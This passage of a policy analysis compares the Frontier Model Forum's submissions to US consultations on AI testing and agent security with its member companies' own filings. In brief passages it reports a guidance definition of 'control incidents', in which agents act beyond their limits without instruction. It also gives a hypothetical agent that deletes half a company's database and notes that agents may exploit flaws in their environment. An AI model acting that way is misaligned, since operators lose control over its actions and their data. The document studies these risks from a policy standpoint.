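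The Forum recommended research and guidance in five areas: how to grant agents access to tools, how several agents should interact, how to resist prompt injection, how to make agents reliable enough for high-stakes work, and how to evaluate them. It was most specific about prompt injection and evaluation. For prompt injection, it wanted NIST to support testing agents against such attacks in highly realistic copies of real working environments. For evaluation, it wanted methods that give repeatable measurements. CAISI had encouraged respondents to send case studies and concrete examples, but the Forum sent few apart from links to work by its members and others.

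CAISI first responded by summarizing the submissions it had received. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that established security principles still apply but need adapting. Many other respondents therefore shared the Forum's general position, which makes it harder to trace any later guidance to the Forum's letter.

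In October, the renamed centre, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency issued more substantial guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The guidance is voluntary and mainly meant for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The agencies advised developers to give an agent only the access its task requires, restrict its connections to the internet, limit communication between agents to intended channels, and assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their surroundings. These practices cover some of what the Forum had requested on tool access and multiple agents.

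The agencies' October guidance, however, is mostly about control incidents, the kind of failure to which the Forum had given the least space. The agencies defined a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take, and that break the limits set for it. A successful prompt injection is therefore not the primary cause of a control incident, because the agent was following an attacker's instructions.

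Other parts of NIST have taken up related subjects. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) is the second post in a NIST series on how computer systems can identify an agent and decide what it may do, a problem the Forum had also raised. In November, NIST published a report on its May workshop about AI incidents, at which the Forum had spoken. The announcement, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), covers attacks on AI systems and harm from unintended actions, and lists among its next steps an update of NIST's general guidelines on responding to computer security incidents. None of these documents is mainly about prompt injection, the Forum's priority.

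### "Safe" and "secure"

The Forum introduces itself in almost the same way in each letter, but alternates between the words "safe" and "secure". In September 2024 it said it was dedicated to the "safe development and deployment" of frontier AI. In its March 2025 letter to the Trump White House, it replaced "safe" with "secure". It used "safe" again in September 2025 and "secure" in March 2026.

The first change looks like tact, since the new administration disliked the vocabulary of AI safety and soon removed the word "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute. The Forum seems to have considered its reader elsewhere in the same letter too. For example, it refers respectfully to an order on AI from Trump's first term and says that better testing would show how foreign models could be used.

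The change of administration alone doesn't explain the wording, because Trump was still president in September 2025, when "safe" came back. The audience may matter more. The September letter went to technical staff writing a testing standard, and the March 2026 letter answered a request explicitly about security. Different people may also have written the letters, or copied the sentence from different templates. Even the White House letter has a heading on "AI security and safety", and the Forum closes it by supporting "secure, safe, and innovative AI development".

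Four sentences are too little evidence to tell which explanation is right. The Forum's requests are better evidence, and they changed much less than its wording. Under both Biden and Trump, it asked for better measurement and for scientists with relevant expertise.

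## How do the Forum's positions compare with its members' own filings?

The Forum and its members agree that the US government should be able to test advanced AI for national security risks. In their own letters, several members also asked the Trump administration to override state AI laws, protect their use of copyrighted material in training and relax limits on chip exports, subjects the Forum left out. The companies disagree with one another, most clearly about exports and about whether the law should ever require testing.

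### The 2024 consultations

The Forum didn't answer NIST's first consultations under Executive Order 14110, but all six of its current members replied when NIST (2023) asked for views on managing the risks of generative AI, on evaluation and on red teaming. Four of them also commented on AI 600-1.

NIST's lists of commenters give only names and dates. They don't show whether Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI wanted the same kind of red teaming in February, or what Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI wanted to change in the profile. It is also unclear which members, if any, commented on AI 800-1 in their own names, so the Forum's four requests on that draft may differ from what each company would have asked for alone.

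In June 2023, a month before the Forum's founding, its future member Anthropic (2023) wrote to the NTIA, which ran its own consultations on AI. The company asked the government to require outside red teaming before a model's release. NIST could organise the tests centrally, or independent researchers could do them. Anthropic also proposed a registry in which developers would record a model's computing infrastructure and safety plans before training it. A year later, the Forum commented on AI 800-1, which was voluntary guidance, and didn't suggest making any of it compulsory.

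In March 2024, two months before it joined the Forum, Meta (2024) argued that an open approach to AI leads to "better, safer products". It was answering the NTIA's consultation on models with downloadable weights. The Forum's four requests to NIST do not cover such models.

The two companies' positions are hard to reconcile. A developer can't recall published weights, so a mandatory test before release would matter most for the kind of model Meta wanted to give away.

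### The AI Action Plan

The closest comparison is from March 2025, when the Forum and all six members answered the White House's request about the AI Action Plan. The Forum's letter is three pages long. Anthropic's response (2025) is ten pages, Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) is twelve, and OpenAI's (2025) is fifteen.

*Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a student paper by Dinesh from Georgetown University, compares the letters of all six members. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* summarises several of them. The table entries for Amazon, Meta and Microsoft come from these two sources, and a dash means neither reports a position.

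| | State AI laws | Copyright and training data | Export controls | Energy | Open models | Government testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Federal law should override them | – | – | Simpler rules for nuclear power and transmission lines | – | Support the science of testing for national security risks |
| Anthropic | Silent | Silent | Tighten them | 50 more gigawatts for AI by 2027 | No general position; government should be able to test them quickly | Expand it; require developers to test if evidence shows critical risks |
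| Google | Federal law should override those on frontier models | Protect fair use | Reduce the burden on US cloud companies | Reform permits and transmission | Silent | Voluntary tests, which other countries would accept |
| Meta | Warns that differing laws raise costs | Executive order declaring training on public data fair use | Exempt open models | Nationwide permit for data centres | Do not restrict them; use them in government | – |
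| Microsoft | Warns against fragmented rules | Open up government and publicly funded data | – | Modernise the grid and permit more data centres | – | – |
| OpenAI | Protect companies that work with the government from them | Protect fair use | Loosen them for friendly countries, keep them strict for China | New transmission lines and faster permits | Both open and closed models are needed | Voluntary, in return for legal protection |
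| Frontier Model Forum | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Voluntary, before and after release |

The Forum and its members mostly agree on testing. Anthropic wanted to preserve the US AI Safety Institute and give government testers access to classified computing facilities. Google made almost exactly the Forum's argument, that the government should test models in areas where it has unique expertise, such as weapons and cyber threats. Amazon wanted federal support for the underlying science, according to Dinesh.

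In their own filings, OpenAI and Google proposed different terms for working with governments. OpenAI proposed protecting developers from liability and from state laws on frontier model security if they voluntarily worked with the government. It cited California's SB 1047, a bill the governor had vetoed in 2024, as an example of such a law. Google wanted a developer's home government to test a model once and other countries to accept the result instead of running their own tests. The Forum had asked for closer cooperation with foreign testing institutes, which could lead to the arrangement Google wanted or to more testing abroad.

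Anthropic went furthest, writing that the government should require developers to test for critical national security risks if there is evidence that AI systems pose them. It said the government first needs the capacity to produce and weigh that evidence. This looks softer than Anthropic's 2023 position, but it still allows for compulsory testing, which the Forum's letter does not mention. A company could endorse the Forum's phrase, "voluntary pre- and post-deployment evaluations", whether it opposes compulsory testing or would accept it later.

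#### What the members asked for on their own

Most members complained about state laws. OpenAI counted 781 AI-related bills introduced in the states by early March, and argued that such laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. It acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override state laws. Google also wanted a single national approach to privacy.

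Google, Meta and OpenAI wanted the government to defend fair use, the doctrine that sometimes lets people use copyrighted works without permission. OpenAI argued that if Chinese developers can train on anything and American ones can't, "the race for AI is effectively over". Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* called it absurd to suggest that American developers would immediately lose the race if they had to pay for data. Meta wanted President Trump to settle the fair use question by executive order, but courts decide what counts as fair use, so an order could do little more than state the administration's view.

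Dinesh found that all six companies wanted faster permits for data centres and their energy supply. Anthropic expected that training a single leading model would take about five gigawatts of power by 2027. OpenAI proposed a law on the scale of the 1956 interstate highway act to expand transmission lines, fibre connections and gas pipelines.

Google also wanted limits on developers' liability. It argued that whoever has the most control over a step should be responsible for it, and that a developer should not be responsible when customers or end users misuse a model. The Forum gave technical reasons for asking NIST to distinguish models from systems, but Google used a similar distinction to argue about who should be liable when something goes wrong.

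#### Where the members disagreed

The sharpest disagreement was over chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration had issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers and limited sales of advanced AI chips to many of them. Buyers in the middle tier could order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without review. Anthropic considered this a smuggling risk and wanted a lower limit. It also wanted export controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia had introduced for sale to China.

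OpenAI wanted to move more countries into the top tier and remove the caps on their computing power. Google thought the rule placed disproportionate burdens on American cloud companies. But OpenAI also wanted strict controls on China, and Google wanted more resources for the agency that enforces the rules. The three companies therefore disagreed mainly about sales to other countries.

The members also disagreed about open models. Meta devoted most of its letter to them and warned that export controls on them would take the United States out of the AI race with China, as Platformer reported. OpenAI called the choice between open and closed models a false one.

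Anthropic had tested R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek distributes freely, and found that it answered most questions about making biological weapons, even clearly malicious ones. Anthropic did not think R1 itself had capabilities that threatened national security, but wanted the government to be able to check future models quickly. It also wanted export restrictions on certain model weights. Meta would presumably have objected if those restrictions covered weights that a company wanted to publish.

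Members differed more mildly over what companies should disclose. Google opposed mandatory disclosures that would reveal trade secrets or show attackers how to get past a model's protections. Anthropic wanted the government to encourage companies to share more about how they develop, test and secure their models, and to work towards a common standard for doing so. Both positions are compatible with the Forum's 2024 request to publish some test details and withhold others, though the two companies would probably disagree over how much to withhold.

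#### What reached the final plan

Specific requests are easier to trace in the White House's plan than general ones. Meta had asked for a nationwide permit for data centres, and OpenAI for exemptions from some environmental reviews. Dinesh found similar measures in the plan and concluded that officials had deliberately drawn on the companies' letters. That is plausible because the requests were so specific, although other respondents may have made them too. The Forum's only comparably distinctive request was for the testbeds at Sandia.

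The paper's broader case for industry influence is weaker. It relies partly on a legal duty to consider comments, which did not apply to the Action Plan. Dinesh also credits Meta with the plan's support for open models, claiming that no other leading company discussed them. But OpenAI did, and PYMNTS reports that the French developer Mistral argued for them. The paper treats the plan's tougher enforcement of chip controls as a defeat for industry, although Anthropic had asked for more enforcement funding.

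The letters also differ in vocabulary. The Frontier Model Forum used the word "safety" eight times in three pages, mostly in the phrase "public safety". Google used it once in twelve pages, and Meta not at all, according to Platformer. Platformer counted only one use in OpenAI's letter, but there are three. The Forum may have been tactful in describing its mission as "secure" development, but all three companies used "safety" less often than it did.

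### The security of AI agents

Five members answered CAISI's 2026 request about AI agents in their own names: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) summarise the consultation in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, written for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. They count more than 80 substantive comments and list none from Meta.

In their letters, the Forum and Google both asked for better ways to measure how secure agents are. Google wanted benchmarks designed specifically for agents, meaning standard sets of tasks for comparing systems. The Forum requested repeatable measurements and realistic test environments, which good benchmarks would need.

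Anthropic and Microsoft argued that existing federal definitions of a security incident do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm, a problem missing from the Forum's five recommended areas for research and guidance. Suppose a company gives an agent permission to manage its customer database, and the agent deletes half the records while trying to tidy them up. The agent has used only the access it was given, so a security team looking for unauthorised access might not classify the deletion as an incident, and therefore might not investigate or report it.

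Federal agencies have since moved in this direction, and their October 2026 definition of a control incident could cover an agent like this one. On this point, the two members' letters were closer to the government's later work than the Forum's, although incidents that developers had disclosed by then gave the agencies their own reasons to act.

Amazon and Microsoft wanted NIST to add material on agents to its existing security standards instead of creating a separate set of rules. Wallsten and Oh Lam describe this as the most common position in the consultation. The Forum's view is compatible with it, but the Forum was mainly concerned with what NIST's guidance still lacks, while Amazon and Microsoft were mainly concerned with where NIST should put it.

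The Forum was more specific about defences. Along with the companies Perplexity, Elastic and CrowdStrike, it argued for at least one layer of fixed rules outside the model. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that other respondents cited attacks that got past existing defences more than 90% of the time. They name no Forum member among the supporters of an outside layer, but their summary gives each position only a few lines, so this is poor evidence that members oppose it, and the summary could easily have left out disagreements among them.

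According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, the Forum mainly answered CAISI's questions on threats, assessment, and wider policy and research. It gave less attention to those on security practices and on limiting and monitoring the environments where agents work. Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI addressed all five groups of questions. A company writing alone can describe its own products, but a joint letter would have to describe practices that differ among competitors.

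Wallsten and Oh Lam also considered whether large companies might shape the standards in their favor. They thought this unlikely for now, because the respondents work in many parts of the industry and no single firm's preferences would prevail. Their reasoning is less reassuring about the Forum's members as a group, which include three of the largest cloud companies as well as leading model developers. When the Forum and a member ask for the same thing, NIST should not count them as two independent opinions.

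### Why does the Forum leave so much out?

The best-documented explanation for these omissions is the Forum's narrow scope. In its Action Plan letter, the Frontier Model Forum presented its requests as priorities "related to our work", and copyright and state privacy laws are plainly outside that work. All six members wanted much the same thing on energy, but the Forum didn't ask for it, so agreement among the members is evidently not enough to put a subject in a Forum letter.

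The need for consensus is a more likely reason than scope for the Forum's silence on open models and compulsory testing, because its members' positions differ on both. Both subjects bear on the threats the Forum covers. Whether people can download a model and remove its safeguards matters a great deal if the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the Forum wants the government to test for such threats. The Forum's reference to "areas of consensus" in 2024 supports this explanation in general, but no public record shows the members discussing either subject and failing to agree.

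The policy against lobbying explains less. It is consistent with the Forum's silence on state laws, which only Congress can override, but the Forum still asked the White House for testbeds at a named laboratory. The policy would therefore seem to allow many of Anthropic's requests too, such as new NIST standards for protecting the computers that train AI models. The Forum did not ask for those standards, even though it has a workstream on securing models.

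The members don't need the Forum to lobby for them, since each can pursue a federal law on copyright or state regulation without first persuading five competitors. Using figures from OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics, Dinesh reports what each company spent on federal lobbying between 2020 and August 2025. Meta spent $90.9 million, Amazon $84.5 million, Google $58.2 million, Microsoft $44.2 million, OpenAI $2.6 million and Anthropic $1.4 million. The total, about $282 million, covers lobbying on every subject, not only AI. The Forum's entire revenue in 2025 was $3 million. In 2024 alone, Microsoft lobbied on 30 bills with AI or a related term in the title.
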